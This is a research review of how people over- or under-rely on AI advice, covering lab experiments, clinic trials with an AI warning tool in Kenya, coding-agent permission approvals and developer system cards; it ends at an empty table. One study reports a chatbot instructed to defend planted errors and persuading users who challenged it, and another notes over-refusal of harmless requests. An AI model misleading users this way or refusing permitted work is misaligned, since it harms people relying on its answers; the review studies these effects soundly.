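Preregistration doesn't stop a developer from planning an easy test. An outside evaluator can help by choosing the questions, grading the model's answers and sampling the errors to show participants, without telling the developer which errors they will see. The evaluator should replace the questions regularly, because published questions can end up in a later model's training data.

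To compare one model with the next, the evaluator also needs similar participants each time. It can keep a fixed pool of eligible people, with set proportions of beginners and experts, and draw a new sample from it for each test. Reusing the same people would be simpler, but they may remember the questions or become warier after learning which answers were wrong. Retesting the old model alongside the new one, with participants randomly assigned to each, would show whether a change in the score came from the model or the people.

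## Do laboratory results hold in ordinary use?

Even an honestly run test can mislead a developer if people treat advice differently in ordinary use. How much this matters depends on whether the developer wants to predict how much people will rely on a model after release, which of two models they will use more appropriately, or whether a change to the interface will help. The level of reliance is the hardest of these to predict, because anything that makes people more or less willing to accept advice will change it.

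Few researchers have directly checked whether laboratory results hold in ordinary use. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to wrong answers from systems such as service chatbots and medical assistants, and finds that studies in real settings are rare. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that vary one condition and from a few field studies that measure reliance more crudely.

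### Answering before seeing the advice

Most reliance experiments ask people for an initial answer, which can itself reduce reliance. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a Harvard experiment on "cognitive forcing", or designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion straight away. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

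People who saw a wrong suggestion straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the three forcing designs combined. The three designs did not differ significantly, so it isn't clear how much answering first helps on its own.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, isolated that effect with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's verdicts along with the X-ray, and the other saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They also found the AI less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its verdicts from the start improved their diagnoses only slightly, because they accepted more of its errors too.

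Fogliato's earlier experiment on predicting re-arrests did not detect this effect, although the later reanalysis by Guo and colleagues found a difference in reliance loss. On balance, a test that asks people for their own answer first probably understates how much they will rely on a chatbot that simply replies to them.

The hypothetical models A and B show how this could affect a comparison. Suppose that people who see the advice at once can tell good advice from bad as well as before, but accept it more readily, so their bias falls by 0.5. In the "advice at once" columns, a switch is any case where someone gives the AI's answer but would have answered differently alone.

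| | Model A, answering first | Model A, advice at once | Model B, answering first | Model B, advice at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 38.9% | 57.2% | 72.6% | 86.0% |
| RAIR | 50% | 69% | 80% | 91% |
| RSR | 80% | 63% | 40% | 23% |
| Final accuracy | 79.2% | 81.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |

Model B's users still accept more advice of both kinds, so the rankings on the first three measures stay the same. But model A now has higher final accuracy, because its users had more to gain from accepting more advice. A developer can check for this by giving some participants the advice immediately.

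### Errors are rarer outside the laboratory

In the Harvard experiment the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, and in several of the experiments described earlier it was wrong half the time. Systems in real use can make far fewer errors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues asked experts to review 1,000 serious warnings that an AI tool produced in Kenyan clinics. The experts rated only 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree.

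This difference can change whether an interface appears to help or harm accuracy. The forcing designs in the Harvard experiment raised accuracy from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed (56% and 57%). Those figures imply that accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong on only 5% of the meals and people had behaved the same way, the forcing designs would have lowered overall accuracy by about 4 points. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Still, a developer that tested the interface only on wrong suggestions would see a large benefit and might release it even though it made most users slightly less accurate.

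People may be less wary when errors are rare. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that people using a chatbot are usually trying to get something done, such as finding a product, and seldom ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. Asking participants to spot fake reviews gives them that prompt.

Researchers also tend to choose difficult cases. Fogliato and colleagues favoured X-rays on which experts had disagreed, to maximise their chance of detecting an effect. According to Raees and Papangelis, people who lack expertise rely more on AI advice as a task gets more complex. Difficult test questions could therefore make people rely on the AI more than usual, while frequent AI errors could make them rely on it less. No standard correction exists for either effect.

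### Different people with different things to lose

In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or online workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. In about half of the 22, the researchers acknowledged that their participants had no relevant expertise or nothing at stake in the task.

Using lay participants to test a tool meant for doctors is a serious problem. The radiologists rarely revised their diagnoses, and neither did the doctors in the studies by Cabitza and colleagues, so a test on online workers could easily suggest that users rely on the tool too much when doctors actually rely on it too little. Lay people are the right participants for testing a general chatbot, but the researcher still chooses their questions, whereas ordinary users choose their own and probably ask more often when they are unsure.

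That changes the comparison between models A and B again. If people on their own are right on 50% of the questions they bring to a chatbot, instead of 70%, the same RAIR and RSR give a final accuracy of 68% with model A and 76% with model B. Because seeing the advice at once favours model A and asking only when unsure favours model B, a developer would have to know the size of both effects to say which model will help people more.

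The effect of higher stakes is less clear. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely on AI less when a correct answer is worth much more to them, and the veterinary radiologists were hardly swayed by early AI verdicts on findings that could be critical or life-threatening. Both results suggest that low-stakes tests exaggerate over-reliance. But a large study of personal advice, described below, found no sign that people were more selective about advice when it had bigger consequences.

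Time pressure and the presence of other people also affect whether users accept an AI's correction. Penda Health, the company that runs the Kenyan clinics, at first had its AI tool check a clinician's plan when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Participants in an online experiment can accept a correction with a mouse click, without anyone watching.

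Experiments also differ from ordinary use in the feedback people get. Most experiments record a single session, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied how reliance changes over time. The colour-judging experiment by Love and colleagues is unusual because people saw the right answer after every attempt. In ordinary use, feedback varies with the task. A programmer may learn within seconds that a chatbot's code doesn't run, while someone who takes its career advice may never find out whether another choice would have been better.

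### Following personal advice

The medical study by Bean and colleagues showed that a chatbot's exam scores and its results with simulated patients poorly predict how well real people do with it. But the participants worked through written scenarios rather than deciding what to do about their own symptoms, and people might behave differently when they are actually ill.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied whether people follow AI advice about their own problems (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). It recruited 2,302 people from a representative UK sample. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship issue with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice.

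The figure is striking, especially as the researchers had told participants to treat the advice with caution, but it doesn't measure over-reliance. The researchers didn't record what participants would have done otherwise, or whether the advice was better than their own plans. Some of the advice was probably easy to follow, and some participants may have said they followed it because they thought the researchers wanted to hear that. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so discussing a personal issue added only about 16 percentage points.

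More than 60% of people reported following advice even when an automated grader rated its stakes as high or very high. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people did not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. This is concerning, but people chose their own topics and the researchers did not vary the stakes, so people with serious problems may have received more suitable advice or been more motivated to act. A separate experiment, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), found that people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. People may consider the quality of an argument without giving much thought to what happens if it's wrong.

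People in the study who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report doing so weeks later. A developer that can't wait for a follow-up could therefore learn something by asking about intentions, although both measures are self-reports. The study also randomly gave the chatbot access to some participants' personal details, which raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. This shows that changing a system can affect what people say they do outside the study, but not that the change made people less careful, because advice tailored to someone's circumstances may deserve to be followed more often.

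Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed these before anyone saw them. The study therefore can't show how people respond to bad personal advice.

### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on how professionals respond to an AI over several months comes from Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check what the clinician types into the patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problems, yellow for an optional comment, and red for a serious warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can then ignore.

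*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which funded the study. About half of the 106 clinicians could see the AI tool's comments. For the others, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording what it would have shown them, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", that is, visits where the tool's last check of some part of the visit still gave a serious warning.

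| | Clinicians who saw the warnings | Clinicians who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, at the start | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, after coaching began | 20% | 40% |
| First check red, at the start | 45% | 45–50% |
| First check red, at the end | 35% | 45–50% |

In the first month, showing the warnings made little difference. Penda reviewed them, found them generally good, and concluded that clinicians were often ignoring advice they should have taken. It then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians each week, and sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and their rank among peers. It had also made the tool faster and more reliable. The left-in-red rate fell to 20%.

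A developer that tested reliance in the first month would have got a very different result two months later, with the same model, clinicians and clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians who saw the warnings made 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month, a difference that could have been due to chance, and 13% fewer in the main period. The developer could not have predicted from laboratory tests of the model alone how well Penda would coach its staff.

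The first-check figures show that clinicians who saw the warnings began to avoid the problems before the tool pointed them out, a change that a one-session test would miss. As people learn from an AI, their initial answers improve and the mistakes that remain may be harder to correct. Their RAIR could then fall even though they are using the tool well.

The left-in-red rate is a rough measure of reliance, because the warnings were not always right and the absence of a warning didn't mean care was good. Reviewing doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red for treatment, but also in 34% of those left in green. The colours had no clear relationship with errors in deciding which tests to order. Once Penda ranked clinicians on the rate, they also had a reason to clear warnings even when this didn't help the patient, perhaps by adding a sentence to the record.

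Two doctors reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance. Calculating RAIR and RSR requires knowing which answers are right. The researcher knows this in an experiment, but in a clinic any uncertainty about what the clinician should have done would carry over into both measures.

### A trial without the coaching

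Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of the same tool in 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. This time clinicians had no added incentives to use it. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 serious warnings and judged that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The share who followed the advice could be 19.5% or 76.8%, depending on how one counts partial adherence. A warning in a clinic may call for a blood test, a different drug and a follow-up visit, and a busy clinician may do one of the three. Experiments with two possible answers don't have this problem.

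The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so they must have ignored some or all of it in at least 521 of the unjustified cases. Under-reliance was therefore the main problem, as it was among the doctors in the simulated diagnosis studies. This is the clearest sign that a laboratory pattern extends to ordinary work, although it concerns only the direction of the problem, not its size.

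Agweyu and colleagues could say much less about over-reliance because their sample contained only 42 questionable warnings. With so few, an estimate of how often clinicians rejected bad advice would have a margin of error of 12 to 15 percentage points if the true rate were between 20% and 80%. An experiment with planted errors could produce a more precise estimate in an afternoon, but the errors would be less realistic.

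Better decisions also don't guarantee measurably healthier patients. Experts reviewing 2,000 records were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't, and after adjustment the difference could have been chance. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. A developer that required a change in patients' health before accepting a reliance result would need a far larger trial.

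### What is likely to carry over

None of these studies measured reliance on the same system in both a laboratory and ordinary use, so the judgements below are predictions based on the evidence above and on how each measure works.

| Measure | Level of the result | Ranking of two models | Direction of an interface effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | No, because it depends on the questions and on people's skill | Only if the gap is large and the questions are typical | Probably |
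| Switch rate | No, and probably too low if people answer first | Probably, if the gap is large | Probably |
| RAIR | No, and probably too low if people answer first | Probably, if the gap is large | Probably |
| RSR | No, and probably too high if people answer first | Uncertain when real errors are rare | Uncertain when real errors are rare |
| Weight of advice | No, because it varies widely between tasks | Uncertain | Uncertain |
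| D-prime | Uncertain, because people may stop checking when errors are rare | Better prospects than for RAIR or RSR alone | Uncertain |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | No, because the benchmark changes with the cases | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Final accuracy | No, unless recalculated for the real error rate and users | Not if the models are close | Not if the effect mainly changes how readily people accept advice |

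D-prime is more promising for ranking models because some known differences between study and use seem to affect mainly how readily people accept advice. The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often both when it was right and when it was wrong, as a change in bias would produce. If two models' users differ in how well they spot errors, that difference may persist despite such a change, though it might not persist if users' attention changed, which no experiment here tested.

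It is hard to judge whether laboratory results on weight of advice hold in ordinary use, because the field studies didn't measure it. People gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's in several laboratory tasks, which is encouraging, but all of those tasks asked them for an initial estimate.

An interface's effect also depends on whether people keep using it. Participants in the Harvard experiment disliked having to think first, and an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM says that people usually abandon such designs in routine use, though professionals may tolerate them when the stakes are high. An earlier version of Penda's tool gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Laboratory experiments can measure how an interface affects people who have to use it, but a developer also needs to find out how many people will use it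 when they have a choice.

We can be more confident in effects that appear in several tasks than in effects from one. Blanchard and colleagues report that describing where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three domains. A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its advice. Even without a field trial, a developer has some reason to prefer describing where the AI tends to fail over giving a general warning.

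Researchers could use Penda's system to test directly whether laboratory results hold in ordinary use. Clinicians type a diagnosis before the tool comments on it, so the record contains their initial answer without anyone having to request it. Researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR from real visits, then give the same clinicians old cases in a test session with the same tool and compare the results. Shadow mode would show how often clinicians change their minds without advice. The comparison would need thousands of visits to include enough real errors, and experts would have to agree on the right answers. It would be harder still for a general chatbot, which seldom has a record of the user's initial answer.

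## What can be measured when there is no single piece of advice to accept?

People often ask a language model for help before they have an answer of their own. Suppose someone plans a trip to Copenhagen in a 20-message conversation with a chatbot. They start without an itinerary, so researchers have nothing to compare the final one with. The chatbot's plan may be only partly right, with a good museum but the wrong opening hours. And there is no correct answer to whether the traveller would have preferred a day at the beach.

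Ibrahim and colleagues note that a chatbot can also influence people through the options it mentions and how it words them. Coding agents edit files and run commands themselves, so their users may see only the finished work and some requests for permission. Researchers therefore can't calculate the switch rate, RAIR, RSR or weight of advice in the usual way.

### Possible substitutes

Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements, mostly without formulas. The table gives a simple way to calculate each.

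| Measure | What researchers log | A simple calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Two versions of a text, such as the model's draft and the user's final version | Words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version |
| Semantic similarity | The same two versions | How close matching sentences or paragraphs are in meaning, as scored by software |
| Acceptance of components | Each claim or suggestion, and whether the user keeps it | Components kept ÷ components offered |
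| Influence over a conversation | The user's draft or stated view after each message | Similarity to the model's suggestions, plotted message by message |
| Checking | Clicks on sources and follow-up questions | Answers checked ÷ answers received |
| Calibration curve | Acceptance of outputs that researchers have graded | Acceptance rate at each level of accuracy |
| Delayed outcomes | Whether users reached their goals, days or weeks later | Success rate of people who followed the advice and of people who didn't |

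Edit distance is easy to compute because it needs only the AI's draft and the user's final version, but it doesn't show whether the edits mattered. Changing one word in a 200-word email gives a distance of 0.005, whether the user replaced "glad" with "happy" or corrected the date of an operation. A distance of zero doesn't show whether the user was careless, because leaving a draft unchanged is sensible if the draft is right.

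When an answer has many parts, evaluators can measure which parts the user accepts, as long as someone grades each part. Suppose an itinerary contains 20 claims, two of them wrong, and the traveller deletes one of the wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate is 95%, but the traveller accepted 100% of the correct claims and 50% of the wrong ones. These two rates are the usual measures of agreement with correct and incorrect advice, applied to parts of an answer. They don't require an initial answer from the traveller, but someone has to check all 20 claims in every itinerary and decide which ones matter.

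Delayed outcomes are a suitable measure for questions that have no correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues would count relying on the model and missing one's goal as over-reliance. Under-reliance would mean missing a goal that one could have reached only by relying on the model. Like any grading by outcome, this can mislead, because someone can follow good advice and still fail. A comparison group without the model would show the model's average effect, but not which users relied on it too much.

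### Does checking lead people to the right answer?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) recorded whether people checked AI answers as well as whether they agreed with them. The 308 American participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column shows d-prime, calculated from the participants' agreement rates.

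| What came with the answer | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Two of the d-primes are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

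Sources alone also gave the highest accuracy, but only because the chatbot was wrong so often. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right more than about 57% of the time, they would be more accurate with both sources and an explanation than with sources alone.

The number of clicks on sources is a poor guide to whether people catch errors. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, those who opened one reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The sources were generally accurate, so most people who checked them still missed the error. Some of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more often.

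Being observed may change how often people check sources. In a preliminary study, 16 people who described their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

People also overlooked errors they could have caught without an outside source. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose naturally in three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

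### Signs of over-reliance in mouse and keyboard logs

If researchers could recognise over-reliance from the way people work, they wouldn't have to grade every output. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for such signs among 77 people recruited from two universities. Participants had 15 minutes for each of these tasks:

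- They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with a chatbot and once without.
- They summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The researchers planted 11 errors in what the chatbot told them about it.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 20 planted errors such as false admission prices.

The researchers also gave the chatbot a wrong ranking for the survival task and instructed it to defend its errors if anyone challenged them. For the summary and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. For the ranking, the score was how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it, scaled to the range of results in the group.

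A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut these logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar windows. Fifty-four of the 154 groups passed their consistency checks, and 18 of those had clearly high or low over-reliance scores. They described five patterns from these.

| Behaviour | Task | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
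| Copying and pasting five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Trip | High |
| Reading the task carefully at the start | Summary and trip | Low |
| Returning to the chatbot's answer for each item | Ranking | High |
| Scrolling quickly to copy or paste a long block, with little detailed editing | Summary | High |
| Pausing for a long time, then writing a follow-up question to the chatbot | Ranking | High |

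Liu and colleagues don't report how accurately these signs identify people who over-rely, and they say they have too little data to build a predictive model. They kept a group only if its average score in the data they had set aside was within 0.15 of its average in the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. This removes unstable groups, but the remaining groups still need testing on new people. No pattern appeared in all three tasks. They also gave each window the score for the whole task, so a minute of careful work counted as a sign of over-reliance if the person was careless in the session overall.

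The last pattern is a problem for anyone who counts follow-up questions as checking. These participants often suspected a mistake, asked the chatbot about it and were persuaded by its reply. If the chatbot had admitted its mistakes, the same behaviour might have shown good judgement.

The scores for the summary and the trip also don't measure under-reliance, because someone who never used the chatbot's answers would keep none of its errors. Copying whole paragraphs is efficient when they are correct, and a 15-minute limit encourages it. A developer could use these signs to decide which sessions to examine, but less copying and pasting wouldn't show that users had got better at judging a model.

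### Judging reliance from transcripts

Transcripts at least show what advice the user received. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied 315 conversations in which 182 university students asked ChatGPT for help with quiz problems in autumn 2023. They labelled whether ChatGPT was correct, whether it addressed the question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right, and used these labels in place of an initial answer. Teaching assistants graded the final answers. GPT-4o assigned the other three labels, after matching human raters more than 85% of the time on fewer than 30 test cases.

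| ChatGPT's advice | Followed, final answer right | Followed, final answer wrong | Not followed, final answer right | Not followed, final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, 22% of students who got good advice from ChatGPT ignored it and failed, and 23% of those who got wrong advice followed it and failed. The paper concludes that the students didn't over-rely on ChatGPT, partly because 46 students made the first mistake and only 13 made the second. However, those counts differ mainly because good advice was almost four times as common as wrong advice.

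GPT-4o's labels are doubtful. Students who followed wrong advice got the right answer in 17 of 30 cases (57%), compared with 65 of 131 (50%) for those who followed correct, relevant advice. If each of the three labels were right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right in about 61% of conversations.

"Followed" is hard to label when a student uses correct advice incorrectly. In one of the paper's examples, a student asked ChatGPT for the formula relating heat to entropy, got the right one, and then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently forgetting to convert Celsius to kelvin. The paper categorizes the student as having followed the advice, but in its explanation describes the student as not following it. Under the outcome-based definition from Ibrahim and colleagues, this would count as over-reliance even though ChatGPT's advice was correct.

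Outside a classroom, nobody grades the final answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, or that the person hands moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI. One Claude model screened the conversations and another rated them from "none" to "severe".

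The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%.

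These last two figures are probably too low, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't return to the same conversation to complain. The ratings are also less certain than their agreement with human ratings suggests. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and always answering "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

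None of these figures is a rate of over-reliance. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to an AI isn't harmful in itself, and a transcript seldom shows what the user would otherwise have done. They separately rate dependency, where people struggle to function without the AI, which is closer to the emotional reliance that some system cards test.

The study does show that user satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring reliance. Among the conversations users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

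### When users approve an agent's actions

Coding agent logs look more like data from a classic reliance experiment, because the user approves or rejects specific requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act and rejected 39% of the plans it presented.

A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were fine or that users had stopped reading them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous commands approves 99.9% and someone who never looks approves 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes them. The higher rejection rate for plans may mean that people read plans more carefully or that plans need changes more often.

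To separate these explanations, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who got through that many requests may have been less careful from the start.

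If the testers approved safe commands 97% of the time, as ordinary users did, their d-prime would be about 0.8, close to that of the hypothetical model A's users, but their bias would be about −1.5, an extreme tendency to approve. These estimates are rough because they combine two groups of people. A bias this strong could still be reasonable if dangerous commands were rare enough.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the result is much better evidence than the approval rate, because the researchers knew the right response was to reject the command. A developer could run a similar test before release.

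Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, summarised on jc-aiwiki, found that the use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among the most experienced. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, which could be a sensible use of their attention.

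Part of the increase may be unrelated to trust. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's study, the default setting at the time required approval for every action. Some people may have taken a while to change it. Now that automatic checking is the default for many users, the same statistic will be an even weaker measure of their choices.

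Users can also review an agent's work later. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software professionals, who often described turning to a language model before documentation or colleagues while continuing to check its output. These self-reports are compatible with a 97% approval rate, because a programmer can approve every command without reading it and then test the finished code thoroughly.

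Anthropic also compared harm in sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks. This measure is closer to what matters than an approval rate, but an AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two systems. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they also don't show how common such harm is overall.

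### Privacy and timing

Logs can cover far more people than an experiment. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people. But privacy protections limit what researchers can learn from logs. Sharma and colleagues worked mainly from automated ratings and summaries of similar conversations, and could analyse each conversation only on its own. So they couldn't follow a person from a piece of advice to its consequences, or see whether that person had checked it elsewhere. Outside researchers can do even less unless the developer gives them access or users donate their conversations.

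Researchers could fill some of these gaps by following up with a sample of users who give permission. They could ask what these users had planned to do, whether they took the advice and how it turned out, and have experts grade the advice. Users who agree may differ from those who don't, particularly if their conversations were about something private.

Logs of how the public uses a model don't exist until its release, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to release it. Logs from the previous model can show which subjects deserve testing, but the new model may make different mistakes. Even after release, it is hard to tell whether the new model caused a change in the logs. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in conversations that users had rated, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.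 They couldn't tell whether the models had caused the increase, because the people leaving ratings, or their trust in AI, may also have changed. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model, as in a laboratory test, would help, and a developer could begin with a small group before a full release.

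## What do developers report about reliance today, and what do rules ask of them?

OpenAI has warned about over-reliance in its system cards since 2023. The test it has since introduced is for emotional reliance, or unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. It grades the chatbot's replies and doesn't record what people do after reading them. Tests of harmful manipulation come closer to measuring reliance because Google DeepMind has run them on human participants. It has also tied them to its framework for managing severe risks. Some current rules and standards mention over-reliance, but none of the four described below requires developers to measure it before releasing a general-purpose model.

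### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card* has a section on over-reliance, which it defines as users excessively trusting and depending on the model. This definition combines a feeling with a behaviour, so it is little help in deciding what to count. Like Ibrahim and colleagues later, OpenAI expected over-reliance to increase as models improved and their mistakes became harder to detect. It also argued that made-up facts can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because a user who finds the model right about familiar subjects may stop checking it on unfamiliar ones.

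The card does report that, in OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding made-up additions to a text it had been given. By OpenAI's own argument, these accuracy gains don't show that users would act on fewer errors.

OpenAI also mentioned early studies suggesting that GPT-4's hedging could increase over-reliance, because users came to trust a model that seemed cautious, but it gave no numbers and didn't describe the studies in that section. Kim and colleagues later found the opposite in their experiment on medical questions, where first-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI. Both effects could be real, since a hedge may make people warier of the answer that contains it and more trusting of answers without one. That would be a problem if the model hedged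 on the wrong answers.

OpenAI also gave some attention to under-reliance. It made GPT-4 refuse prohibited requests more strictly and harmless requests less often, partly so that users wouldn't learn to disregard its refusals. For everything else, OpenAI depended heavily on the companies that build products with its models, advising them to document what their systems can't do and to tell users to evaluate the output critically.

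In 2024 the concern widened to include emotional attachment. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers looked for problems with a model that could hold spoken conversations, including anthropomorphism, or treating the model as if it were human. In the last phase, 65 testers used the voice mode in the iPhone app, so OpenAI did observe people using something close to the finished product. But the testers were there to find faults, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would become attached. ConductAtlas' summary of the card, *Emotional Over-Reliance and Anthropomorphization Risk*, describes OpenAI's worry that an expressive voice could lead people, especially vulnerable people, to form unhealthy attachments.

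### How the emotional reliance test works

A year later, OpenAI introduced a test for this worry. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, one from 15 August and one that OpenAI released on 3 October after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. Each version replies to a set of difficult cases, and another language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence. The score is the share of replies that don't.

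The score rose from 0.507 to 0.976, meaning the share of unacceptable replies fell from 49.3% to 2.4%. This result is useful because a chatbot that stops encouraging people to depend on it is probably better for them. But the test only checks whether replies follow the policy. It involves no users, so it can't show whether someone becomes dependent over weeks and, for example, stops calling friends.

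Emotional reliance also differs from reliance on advice. How attached someone is to a chatbot doesn't determine whether they check the doses it suggests. The addendum shows that the two problems can diverge. The update from the August version to the October version nearly doubled the emotional reliance score, but the share of wrong answers on a test of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%, giving users slightly more errors to catch.

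The improvement probably looks larger on this test than it would in ordinary conversations. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the older version's low score. It warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. OpenAI reports that the update as a whole produced 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of what the company wanted, compared with about 95% fewer unacceptable replies on the emotional reliance test.

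The grading model can also make mistakes. If it wrongly failed two acceptable replies in every hundred, a perfect model would score 0.98, almost the same as the October version. The test can detect a model that often encourages dependence, but it is much less able to rank two models that rarely do.

OpenAI repeated the test for later models, and the table includes the scores it published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. "Instant" and "Thinking" are versions of the same model generation, and Thinking reasons at length before it answers.

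| Published | Model | Emotional reliance score |
|---|---|---|
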